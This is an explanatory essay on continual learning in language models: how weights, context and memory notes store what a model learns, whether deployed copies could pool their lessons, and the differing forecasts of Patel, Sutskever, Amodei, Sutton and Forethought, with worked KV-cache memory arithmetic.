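# Continual learning and whether deployed copies of an AI model can share what they learn

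## How a language model learns, and what a deployed copy keeps

Continual learning is the ability of a system to keep improving from new experience without losing what it could already do. Most language models on the market do this only in part. The developer trains a model and releases it, and the numbers inside it then stay the same until the next release, however much work it does. This limitation has drawn attention partly because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. If each copy could learn a different job and every copy could then take over what the others had learned, the model would build up experience in a way that no person can, since two people cannot merge their experience. Here, pooling means combining lessons in this way. Whether it could work depends on how these models learn and where a copy stores what it has learned.

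### Training

A language model is a neural network, a large web of connected, simple computing units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

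During training, learning means changing the weights. The training software feeds the network an example and computes a single number, the loss, for how far the output fell from the desired one. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

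where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the gradient (the list of slopes, one per weight) and $\eta$ for a small step size. That is one gradient update, and a training run consists of a great many of them. An ordinary update can move any of the weights, including those that support everything else the model can do. A new lesson gets no compartment of its own, and several of the difficulties with continual learning start from there.

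The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the network learns from billions or trillions of examples. A language model does this mostly by predicting the next token. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the updates increase the likelihood of outputs that earn a reward, such as correct answers in mathematics or code that passes its tests. At any point, the developer can save the weights as a checkpoint, a version of the model that it can test, deploy or go back to.

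The weights of each released version of a model stay fixed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a release date of September 1, 2026 and a training data cutoff of June 2026, so information about events in July can reach that model only as text that a person or a search supplies. Developers can still change the weights in a later version, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers who gather feedback after deployment and keep fine-tuning without repeating pretraining.

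### Context

A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies of a version have the same weights but differ in their context, which is the text and other input that the model can take into account at one time. The context holds the user's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the copy's own earlier output, up to a maximum size. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages and lists several models at a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages at the same rate.

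For each token in the context, the layers of the network compute two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to find the relevant tokens, and draws on their values. The model stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again at every step. The cache gains an entry with each new token, so a long conversation takes up a lot of memory on the chip. Providers can keep the cache for a while to make a follow-up request on the same text cheaper. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a directory entry for an OpenAI model, gives retention periods of 30 minutes and 12 hours. Providers then delete the cache, and none of its contents enter the model's weights.

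A model can still get better at a task within its context. If it is shown three invoices with the right bookkeeping entries, it will often handle the fourth in the same way. *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this in-context learning as adaptation to new tasks without updates to the model's parameters, which here means its weights. The three invoices change the model's input while its weights stay the same.

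### One correction, three fates

Suppose an accounting firm uses a copy to enter invoices for a building contractor. The contractor bills a customer $20,000, and the copy records the full amount as due in 30 days. A bookkeeper corrects the entry, explaining that this contractor's customers hold back 5% of every bill until the work passes inspection. Only $19,000 is due in 30 days, and the other $1,000, called a retention, belongs in a separate account. The correction is now in the copy's context, a few dozen tokens among thousands, and the copy mostly splits the contractor's invoices correctly for the rest of the session. It can still make mistakes because accuracy can fall as a context gets very long. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, lists this among other failures.

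Then the session ends. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers, each new session starts by default with an empty context, and any state the agent had built up is gone. (An agent is a model that software has set up to carry out tasks with tools.) The copy that starts work the next morning has the same weights as yesterday's but no record of the bookkeeper's message, so it books $20,000. Praise or complaints during the session make no difference, because feedback in a chat does not change the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* argues that this is a good thing for current models. If every user's feedback updated the model, malicious users could easily make it racist, and enough well-meaning ones would probably gradually undo its original training.

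The copy can also write the correction down before the session ends. In the system that Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes, the copy issues a command to create a file containing a line such as "Contractor X: 5% retention on every invoice, separate account". The firm's software runs the command and stores the file. At the start of a later session, the copy requests a list of the files and then the one that looks relevant, and the software adds that file's text to the context. The copy must find the right file and apply the note every time, and the note uses up some of the context.

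ChatGPT has a more automatic version. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through a user's past chats and writes the notes without being asked. OpenAI built it partly because old notes go out of date. For example, a note that a user is "going to Singapore in July" is wrong by August. The contractor's note can go out of date too. If its customers agree to hold back 3% starting next year, the old note does harm until a person or process revises it.

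Several agents can also read from one store of notes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a store that a whole organization can read but not edit, alongside personal stores that agents can both read and edit. The firm could therefore make the retention rule available to all its copies within minutes. This is a modest form of pooling, because copies at other accounting firms get none of the notes and sharing can be restricted even within one firm. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains that notes from a workspace's public channels are available across the workspace, while those from a private channel stay in that channel.

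In the third case, the developer trains the weights on the correction. It turns the exchange into training examples, probably many variations on a contractor's invoice with the right entries beside it, and runs gradient updates until the model makes those entries with nothing about retentions in its context. (One method, context distillation, trains the model to answer without the note as it would with it.) The developer then deploys the new checkpoint. Every copy at every firm has then learned the correction and doesn't need to look up a file or use context space for it.

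Training the rule into the weights has drawbacks that the note did not. The model may learn the rule too broadly and start holding back 5% of a bakery's invoices as well. The update also changes weights that other abilities depend on, and it can damage those abilities. When the damage is severe, it is called catastrophic forgetting. Mistakes are also harder to undo. Anthropic's note stores keep earlier versions of each note for at least 30 days, and an administrator can copy an old version back into place. *Always-On Agents* (2026) compares the two methods and points out that, after an edit to the weights, there is no log showing what the old fact was or how to bring it back. The developer can return to the previous checkpoint, but the model then loses everything else it learned in the new one.

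### Three meanings of continual learning

People use "continual learning" for all three of these, and some of the disagreement about whether language models have it is about the word. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate the meanings by what adapts: the context, which resets when the session ends; an external store, which persists; or the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) expresses the same distinction in notation, with $\theta_n$ for the weights and $s_n$ for everything else that a system carries forward after its $n$-th round of experience. Learning in context, or through notes with a frozen model, updates $s_n$ to $s_{n+1}$ but leaves the weights unchanged, so $\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n$. Learning through weights changes $\theta$ too.

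In the older research literature, continual learning meant only the last of these. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe the classical problem, in which tasks $\mathcal{T}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{T}_K$ arrive one after another. At step $k$ the learner trains on task $k$, with little or no data from earlier tasks, and aims for a low total loss over all $k$ tasks so far. They argue that the term must now also cover memory files, skill libraries and learning at the time of use. Transformer uses the narrow sense, in which a model learns only when its weights are updated, and compares a model with notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* calls the boundary between in-context learning and learning in the weights artificial, because animal brains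 have no such hard line and change on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

For pooling, the practical difference between these meanings matters more than which one we call learning. The weights are the one thing that all copies of a model have in common, so the strong claim that a lesson from one copy could become a skill of every copy depends on the third meaning, in which the weights change. If the other two, long contexts and good notes, work well enough, the weights don't need to change during deployment.

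Even the third meaning has an unclear boundary. An online weight update is a change to a deployed model's weights based on its recent use. Pacchiardi and colleagues reserve their third level for systems that adapt continuously and by themselves, which excludes new versions that a provider releases. By that definition, the maker of the code editor Cursor does not have a continually learning model, even though it retrains on its users' sessions and ships the result. The lessons still end up in the weights, so the only difference for the accounting firm would be a delay in receiving them.

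### From one copy to all the others

For the retention rule to spread through the weights from one copy at one firm to every copy, someone has to record the experience, decide what in it is worth learning, train the shared weights on it, and then test and redeploy the new checkpoint.

Ordinary work constantly produces feedback that could be recorded. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gives examples: a customer accepts or rejects a proposed solution, a worker edits a draft before sending it, or a document passes or fails a compliance check. The paper distinguishes feedback that only marks an answer right or wrong from a correction that supplies the right answer. The bookkeeper's message is a correction, which is more informative, but it is in the firm's records. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its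 models if the user has left a setting on, but by default it does not train on content from Team, Enterprise or Education customers. An accounting firm is likely to be one of those customers, so developers may not see the most valuable feedback.

Suppose they do. The bookkeeper's message mixes a general point (builders' customers often hold back money, which belongs in its own account) with a particular one (the figure is 5% for this contractor) and with facts the client would not want to share, such as whom it bills and how much. Only the general point should go into weights that competitors also use. Some corrections from real offices will also be wrong, and a few will be malicious, unlike the perfectly reliable feedback that Tablan and colleagues gave their agents in order to study learning separately from noise. The second step therefore raises the problem of who or what will select the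 lessons that are true, general and fit to share, from far more sessions than people could read.

Training carries three risks. New updates may destroy old abilities. A lesson that worked as text in the context may, once trained into the weights, become something the model can recite but not use. Lessons from thousands of firms may also conflict when combined in one model, for instance when firms have good reasons to record their retentions differently.

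The remaining difficulty is testing. Tablan and colleagues count new evaluations and safety checks among the costs of every weight update, and they think the combined costs are prohibitive for many organizations. Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that a learning system would ideally be tested after each adaptation, but that this is infeasible when adaptations are frequent and differ from user to user. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos that if a model keeps learning after deployment, the safety tests it passed beforehand may no longer be valid. If a developer insists on testing each checkpoint before release, the testing limits how quickly it can spread lessons, even if training takes only an afternoon.

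## The view that copies will pool their experience once their weights can learn on the job

The simplest case for pooling rests on a difference between digital computers and brains. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a 2023 talk, the University of Toronto computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton imagines an analog computer that, like a brain, stores what it learns in physical properties particular to its own hardware. Its knowledge is lost when the machine stops working. A younger machine can learn from it only by imitating its outputs, and such "education is a slow and painful process". A digital model's weights are numbers that can be copied to any suitable chip, so thousands of identical copies can look at different data and "share what they have learned very efficiently by averaging their weight changes". Hinton thinks this is why chatbots such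 as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Chatbots learned all that in training, where the averaging is exact. Suppose $N$ copies start with the same weights $\theta$ and the training software gives each a different text. Copy $i$ computes the gradient of the loss on its own text, $\nabla L_i(\theta)$. The software averages the gradients and makes the same change to every copy:

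$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

The average of the copies' gradients is the gradient of the average loss, so a single copy that had read all $N$ texts would have taken exactly the same step. This works only because the copies have identical weights each time they compute a gradient, and because each text contains the correct answers, which are the tokens that actually come next.

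Copies in different jobs don't meet these conditions. Suppose their weights could change at work, and one copy spent a month on invoices while another spent it on insurance claims. After the first change, the two copies would have different weights, so each would compute its later changes from a different starting point. Averaging their changes would not produce what one copy would have learned from doing both jobs, and the averaged model might even do both jobs worse. Averaging also weakens rare lessons. If one copy in 10,000 moves a weight by 0.01 to learn the contractor's retention rule, and the rest leave that weight alone, the average moves it by 0.000001. Adding the changes together would keep the rare lesson at full strength, but it would also multiply any change that every copy had made by 10,000.

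A developer could instead leave the deployed copies unchanged, collect records of their work and train one model on all those records. Hinton's averaging would then apply, since the copies used in training keep the same weights. Someone would still have to get a training signal from a month of invoices, and the firms would have to hand over the records. So Hinton explains why digital models can share what they learn, but not how deployed copies would share what they learn at work.

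### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has done the most to extend the idea to jobs. He did so mainly in three essays: one of June 2025 for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, and the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

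1. People are useful at work mainly because they learn there. They build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practice.
2. Much of what they learn is particular to one firm or one task and changes from day to day, so a developer can't train all of it into a model beforehand.
3. The most valuable information for a model to learn from appears only once the model is at work.
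4. Notes and ever-longer contexts can't hold enough of what a worker learns, so the weights have to change.
5. Some method will eventually let a model learn on the job as well as a person does.
6. Copies of a model can merge what they have learned, and people can't.
7. Copies can work in every part of the economy at the same time.

Patel concludes that "one AI is basically learning how to do every single job in the world". Such a system might effectively become a superintelligence, even if nobody improved its algorithms further. He calls this a broadly deployed intelligence explosion, to distinguish it from the more familiar scenario in which AI systems write the code for smarter successors.

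Patel's example for the second premise comes from a dinner conversation. A biologist said she had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why firms hire people. In his view, nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task, whereas a person just picks these things up.

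Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also made part of this argument in Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, though people often credit him with all of it. Sutskever said that "a human being is not an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, here meaning a system that can already do everything), because a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning. He compared the system he wants to build to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a very good student who knows little and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn every job, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job, and Sutskever agreed.

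The statements about merging all come from Patel, who described copies learning different jobs and "amalgamating their learnings", and added that "humans can't merge our minds in the same way". When he asked whether an intelligence explosion would follow, Sutskever predicted rapid economic growth but said its pace is hard to know, because the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. Patel later argued that one company could have a copy learn each job in the economy. Sutskever called the argument valid but rejected its conclusion, saying "my strong intuition is that it will not go this way". He expects companies to specialize, with one very good at litigation and another at some other complicated business, because each will have put a great deal of computing and experience into its own field and a rival won't want to learn it from scratch. Transformer correctly reported that Sutskever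 agreed with Patel about the importance of continual learning, but the two disagree about whether it leads to one model with every skill.

### Why the lessons would have to reach the weights

Patel's case for learning from deployment starts from the observation that AI agents improved at using computers much more slowly than at writing code. Reinforcement learning ought to work well for a task like ordering an item from a website, since it is easy to check whether the agent ordered the right one. Patel's explanation is that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. A developer can give a thousand copies the same programming problem in identical sandboxes and reinforce whatever works, but it can't send a thousand copies through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon will detect and block them. Software clones of common websites may solve this for computer use, but they won't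 help much with building a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. These attempts take months or years, and nobody can rerun one a thousand times with small variations to find out which move mattered.

Patel says developers are betting that enough practice on tasks that can be replayed will give a model a general ability to learn anything else within the context. He calls this an open empirical question. But even if they are right, he argues, what a copy learns is wasted if it never gets back into the weights. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing goes to serving users, and that this work currently does almost nothing to improve the model, even though it is where the model's real mistakes appear. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but never an internship.

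Patel argues that a copy cannot pass on everything it learns by writing it down. His best-known example, given most fully in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), is about learning the saxophone. A student who has never touched a saxophone tries to play one, writes notes on what went wrong and leaves. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes, tries to play and adds to them. Patel claims that even an endless line of students could not produce a text that would let the next one play well on the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to accumulate in a brain. He thinks the files that an AI agent leaves for its successor have the same limit.

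The saxophone example is persuasive about learning an instrument, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubted that it carries over to language models. A model can have hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes in context and fetch far more. It can also write and keep tools as well as advice, and attempt a task from exactly the same starting state as often as the user likes. With enough iterations, Mowshowitz wrote, he could produce a computer program that operated a robot to play the saxophone. The students in the example also have never played anything, whereas a model has already learned from an enormous amount of bookkeeping, law and code, so a short note may be enough to point it to a skill that it mostly has. One line of text, for instance, fully conveys the retention rule. Sensing which of a client's odd invoices deserves a phone call is closer to playing the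 saxophone, because it is harder to convey in a note. The argument depends heavily on how much ordinary work is of each kind, which the example can't settle.

Patel also bases an argument on how much information a model stores per token. His example is Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, the finished model stores about 0.075 bits for each token of training text. Its KV cache, which holds the context, grows by 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. A context of a million tokens therefore needs about 320 gigabytes for one user. The context keeps nearly everything but takes up a lot of memory, while the weights retain very little of each token. Patel thinks this compression is part of what makes people good at their jobs, since an experienced worker has intuitions and a broad picture rather than a transcript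 of each day. The comparison exaggerates the gap for newer designs. Patel more or less grants this when he mentions working methods for compressing the cache, and he doubts that architecture is the real bottleneck.

### The step from learning to merging

Patel mainly argues that models need to learn on the job. He says much less about how copies would merge what they learned, although without merging they would be a fleet of good employees rather than a superintelligence. In his interview with Sutskever, Patel argued briefly that merging must be possible because people exist, digital computers exist, and one only has to combine the two. People show that a system can learn from little data, and computers show that we can copy a digital system exactly, but neither shows that two networks with different experience can become one network with both sets of skills.

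Copying a model is different from merging what several copies have learned. If one copy becomes an excellent tax accountant, the developer can make 10,000 excellent tax accountants within hours. No human firm can do this, and it requires no merging. But if another copy has meanwhile become an excellent litigator, copying only gives the developer two kinds of specialist, while Patel's conclusion requires a single model with both skills.

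The closest Patel's essays come to describing a mechanism is an idea from Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra. Agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on all of it in batches. The agents could be specialists, each with a common core of reasoning ability plus the knowledge for one job. Patel's June 2026 essay sketches how this might look at the end of 2027. A copy works alongside a person for a week, and if the person gives it a thumbs up, the base model is trained on what the copy learned. Every user would then benefit from everyone else's sessions. One candidate method for this training is on-policy self-distillation, a form of context distillation.

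In August 2026 Patel acknowledged that he was glossing over the difference between updating one user's weights and pooling many separately updated versions into the main model. He wrote that pooling might be harder, "but in due time that too will be solved", and gave no argument for this. In the same list of predictions, he said that AI minds will become more diverse as they learn from different experience, which fits awkwardly with pooling unless he means the models of rival companies.

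He does give an economic reason why developers wouldn't want a separate set of weights for every customer. A chip works efficiently when it processes many requests with the same weights at once, and he puts the best number for DeepSeek V3 above 2,400. A big company could generate that much traffic for its own version, but an individual with private weights might need 100 times as much computing per request. Small customers would therefore have to share all or most of their weights, whether or not sharing improved the model.

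### 200 working years in a week

Suppose 10,000 copies each work a 40-hour week, for a total of 400,000 hours. A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year works 2,000 hours, so the copies collect about 200 working years of experience in one week. If pooling worked perfectly, every copy would start the next week with all of that experience.

The copies would not have 200 years' worth of lessons, because many of their hours would repeat each other. A problem that an accountant meets once a year would come up about 200 times in that week, and the last 190 would add little. A problem that comes up once in 2,000 working years would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all. Patel made this point himself in December 2025, using consultants as his example. He said that the first 1,000 copies learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less, and he doubted that the millionth would see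 anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suggested that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies. If, hypothetically, the number of distinct lessons grew with the square root of the hours, 10,000 copies would learn 100 times as much in a week as one copy, rather than 10,000 times as much. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay replied that many jobs have long tails of unusual cases, and that this matters for whether AI can replace a worker or only help one. In those jobs, the later copies would keep finding new things for longer.

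Repetition is still useful because it shows whether a correction was a fluke, and current training methods depend on it. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026 that he thinks products whose weights already learn from use have succeeded only by learning the same thing from a huge number of users. This is a problem for the pooling argument, because a fleet's great advantage over a person is that some copy will encounter the rare case, and current methods can't learn a rare case well from a single example.

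More copies also can't shorten a wait. The contractor's retentions fall due only after an inspection, which may be eight months away. After one week, the 10,000 copies have worked a combined 200 years, but none has followed a new building job to its inspection. Sutskever had a related doubt. He expected diminishing returns from running many copies of one researcher, because a team needs people who think differently.

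### What the learner still lacks

People who want models to learn on the job disagree about the main obstacle. Patel thinks it is mostly sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example. He puts models at about a millionth of human efficiency during training, so a session with plenty of material for a person to learn from has far too little for a gradient-trained model. O'Neill, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts the number but thinks it measures "the wrong loop", since pretraining is the wasteful stage that produces the model. Patel anticipates a similar reply, that developers pay for training once and what counts for users is how quickly the model learns within a session. That is a good answer for learning in context, but putting the session into the weights would bring back the slow kind of learning.

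Patel speculates that a model could get more out of limited experience by building a simulation of its workplace and practicing there, which he calls dreaming. A feature of the same name appeared in leaked source code for Anthropic's Claude Code. He guessed that it would mostly have the model write notes for itself, whereas his version would change the weights. He cites EfficientZero as a precedent. It could probably beat a novice human at an unfamiliar Atari game after both had played for two hours, because it played dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. He admits that an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

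Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saw no difference in kind between human learning and reinforcement learning. He said people notice when something goes well or badly and learn efficiently from it. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each update, but they were already improving at both. He also saw a weak point in the leap to superintelligence, since learning from few examples might take an enormous amount of computing per example. If it didn't, he thought the consequences would be dramatic. He put the computing in a human lifetime at perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations and expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ before long, equal to over 3,000 lifetimes.

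Sutskever thinks the missing piece is generalization. He finds it obvious that models generalize far worse than people. His example is a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each turn, because the teenager already has a robust sense of how well the drive is going. Sutskever told Patel that he has ideas about the principle behind this but can't discuss them.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think the whole approach needs replacing. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Sutton objected even to the phrase "continual learning", because "All learning is continual" and a system whose weights never change isn't learning. Javed blamed a gap in the algorithms, since updating a whole model on one example damages what it knew before. Companies avoid this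 by averaging over a large batch of examples from many users, which works for lessons the users share. But Javed wants to teach his own version something specific and doesn't "want to fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

Their remedy is to give every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights hardly move in response to a new example, and to keep adding fresh units to the network (an approach they call continual backpropagation). A developer couldn't add this method to an existing model and would have to train one from scratch, which would learn how to learn while it learned everything else. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems.

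Sutton and Javed disagree completely with Patel about what happens next. Sutton expects people to copy a trained agent and let the copy carry on learning, so that it doesn't have to start over. But he expects the result to be many separate minds with the same design. Javed argues that the world holds infinitely many things to learn, more than any one system could take in, so there will always be several systems learning from their own experience. Both are among the people most committed to learning on the job, and their views count against a single model that ends up with all the lessons, though copies could still pool some of them.

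*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, reaches a conclusion similar to Patel's by a different argument. Forethought accepts that today's methods would need far too much data to learn every job. But it expects AI systems that have become very good at AI research to invent a learner that needs no more examples than a person, and to do so inside a data center before wide deployment begins. Forethought argues that a method developed on digital exercises would work in a real office because learning methods transfer well, even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method mastered both. Human learning evolved on the savanna and can handle string theory. These examples show that methods can transfer to very different tasks, but they may not be typical, since we remember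 them because the methods transferred.

Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in each job could give such a learner about 300 years of experience by recording their screens and surroundings for four months. This total has the same weakness as the 200 years above, because no recording follows anything for longer than four months. To learn skills that belong to a single role, the AI would have to shadow the one person in that role.

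Forethought is more worried that firms will refuse to share their knowledge, which could happen even if every technical problem were solved. If a firm's knowledge is its advantage over competitors, it has little reason to put that knowledge into a model that its competitors also use. The AI company could offer the firm more money for its knowledge than the firm could ever earn from it, but Forethought thinks the firm would more plausibly get a version of the model trained on its data and used nowhere else. Such deals would let models learn on the job but would largely prevent pooling, and Forethought concedes that learning would be slower as a result.

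Some researchers who build models also think on-the-job learning could be an obstacle. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, from September 2026, Patel asked three of them for the most likely technical reason the world might not be full of superintelligences in 2036. Millidge described a future in which models excel at whatever people turn into a test but fail to generalize beyond it, and continual learning proves extremely hard. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed and added that models might still be limited by their weakest points, such as poor judgment and an inability to check their own work. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, said the answer depended on how far the current recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Millidge thought a persistent failure to generalize was unlikely, though.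 These answers concern whether a model can become a good learner at all, which has to happen before copies can merge what they learn.

### When they expect it

In June 2025 Patel put even odds on an AI being able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. His test was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his taste and his audience as well as a human editor does. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that he put the same odds on the end of 2028. He thought AI would soon speed up AI research, so an invention that seemed due in 2032 would arrive years sooner. In November 2025 Sutskever forecast that a system that learns as well as a human, and becomes superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045.

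That December Patel predicted that labs would release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level would take another 5 to 10 years. Others expected it much sooner. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggesting that the problem is easier than it looks. With a few weeks of 2026 left, released models still have fixed weights. Douglas's prediction therefore looks wrong if he meant learning in the weights, and is arguable if good use of context counts as continual learning.

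Patel has since changed his mind about the timing. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build a human-like learner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, 2026, he wrote that he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year he would have said it was most of a decade away. He changed his estimate because of how quickly AI had started solving major problems in mathematics and because of evidence that it was already speeding up AI research.

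In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel repeated that the missing learning abilities hold models back, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". However, he now expects automated research to come before copies learn one job after another, much as Kokotajlo argued in 2025 and Forethought argues now. He used to see pooled experience as the likely cause of superintelligence, and now sees it as one of the things a superintelligence might do.

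## The view that long context and written notes are enough

Patel wants models to learn in their weights because he doubts that notes and ever-longer contexts can hold what a worker learns on the job. Amodei thinks they may hold enough, as he argued to Patel in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

### Amodei's case

Training on a very wide range of text and tasks gives a model broader knowledge than any person has. Amodei said that a model has more knowledge than he does of samurai, baseball and low-pass filters, and that this breadth alone might make models better than people at everything. The model can then learn the details of a particular job from its context. He called in-context learning a slightly weaker and shorter-lived version of human learning on the job. He would need days or weeks to read a million tokens, so a million tokens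 of a firm's records in a model's context is about as much as a new employee could read in that time. He wasn't certain, but he thought that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He was sure they were enough for AI to earn trillions of dollars.

Amodei's main evidence was programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves, and unfamiliarity with the user's codebase is not one of the main complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Patel replied that code is a special case, because a codebase is a written memory of the whole project and he doesn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his view. If a new programmer needs six months to understand the code, and the model gets the same understanding by reading it, then the model has learned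 that part of the job in its context.

Amodei's answer works for any job whose knowledge is written down. The accounting firm's ledger shows how it booked the contractor's earlier invoices, so a copy that read three years of entries would probably work out the 5% retention without being corrected. But the ledger doesn't show why the bookkeeper phoned one client about an odd invoice and let another client's pass. Amodei expects AI to recover much of this unwritten knowledge by looking around and asking. For Patel's test case, a video editor with six months' experience, Amodei said the AI would study the old interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions online, and would question Patel and his staff. He gave roughly even odds that this would happen within one to three years. But Patel said that in his experience models do perhaps a "seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips from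 a transcript, and that he has found no way to coach them as he would coach an employee.

Amodei also saw a good chance of solving continual learning itself, which he described as a single model learning on the job, within a year or two, that is, by early 2028. One of the methods he listed was a longer context, so the forecast could come true without any change to a deployed model's weights.

Patel objected that context lengths had grown quickly until 2023, when they reached 128,000 tokens, but much more slowly since. He added that users find models get worse as the context fills up. Amodei called this an engineering problem rather than a research problem. He said developers have to train models on longer contexts and then find the memory to serve them, and that the decline may come from serving a model at lengths it didn't see in training. Patel later used this answer against him on the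 Dwarkesh Podcast, writing that if training on short contexts doesn't prepare a model for long ones, then training on office tasks may not prepare it to build a business. He admitted that he might be reading too much into the remark.

### Three years of work in one context

Some arithmetic shows how big the engineering problem is. Suppose a worker takes in 40,000 tokens a day, or about 100 pages. Over three years without a day off, that comes to

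$$40{,}000 \times 365 \times 3 = 43.8 \text{ million tokens}$$

which is about 44 times a context of one million tokens. The memory needed depends on the model. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives a general formula for the size of the cache, in bytes per token:

$$2 \times L \times n_{kv} \times d_h \times w$$

The 2 stands for one key and one value, $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ is the number of separate sets of keys and values in each layer, $d_h$ is how many numbers are in each key or value, and $w$ is the number of bytes per number. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, has 80 layers with 8 sets each, 128 numbers per key or value, and 2 bytes per number. Multiplying these gives 327,680 bytes, which is Patel's 320 KB. Three years of one worker's history would therefore need about 14 terabytes, about 100 times the 140 gigabytes that the model's weights take up. It would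 fill the fast memory of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

Newer designs need far less:

| Model | Cache per token (bytes) | Cache for 43.8 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 327,680 | 14.4 TB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 70,000 | 3.1 TB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536 | 2.9 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.039 TB |

DeepSeek-V3, whose figure comes from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), compresses each layer's keys and values into one short list. *Minima-KV* (2026) explains that only 16 of Qwen3.6-27B's 64 layers keep an entry for every token. The other 48 keep a running state of fixed size. Storing the cache at lower precision would halve the figure in the table. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a cache about 2% the size of a common older design's at a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor whose cache is a quarter of that size, because several layers share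 the same entries and each stored number takes only four bits. Each layer also has a separate cache for the most recent tokens, which stops growing at a fixed size.

At 890 bytes per token, three years of work would take up 39 gigabytes, less than half the memory of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Speed at long context has also improved. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) gives the example of a small Llama model on one H100, whose total output across users falls from about 10,000 tokens a second to 130 when each user's context grows from about 1,000 tokens to 128,000. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the computing needed for each new token by only a quarter. So far, the evidence supports Amodei's claim that longer contexts are a matter of engineering.

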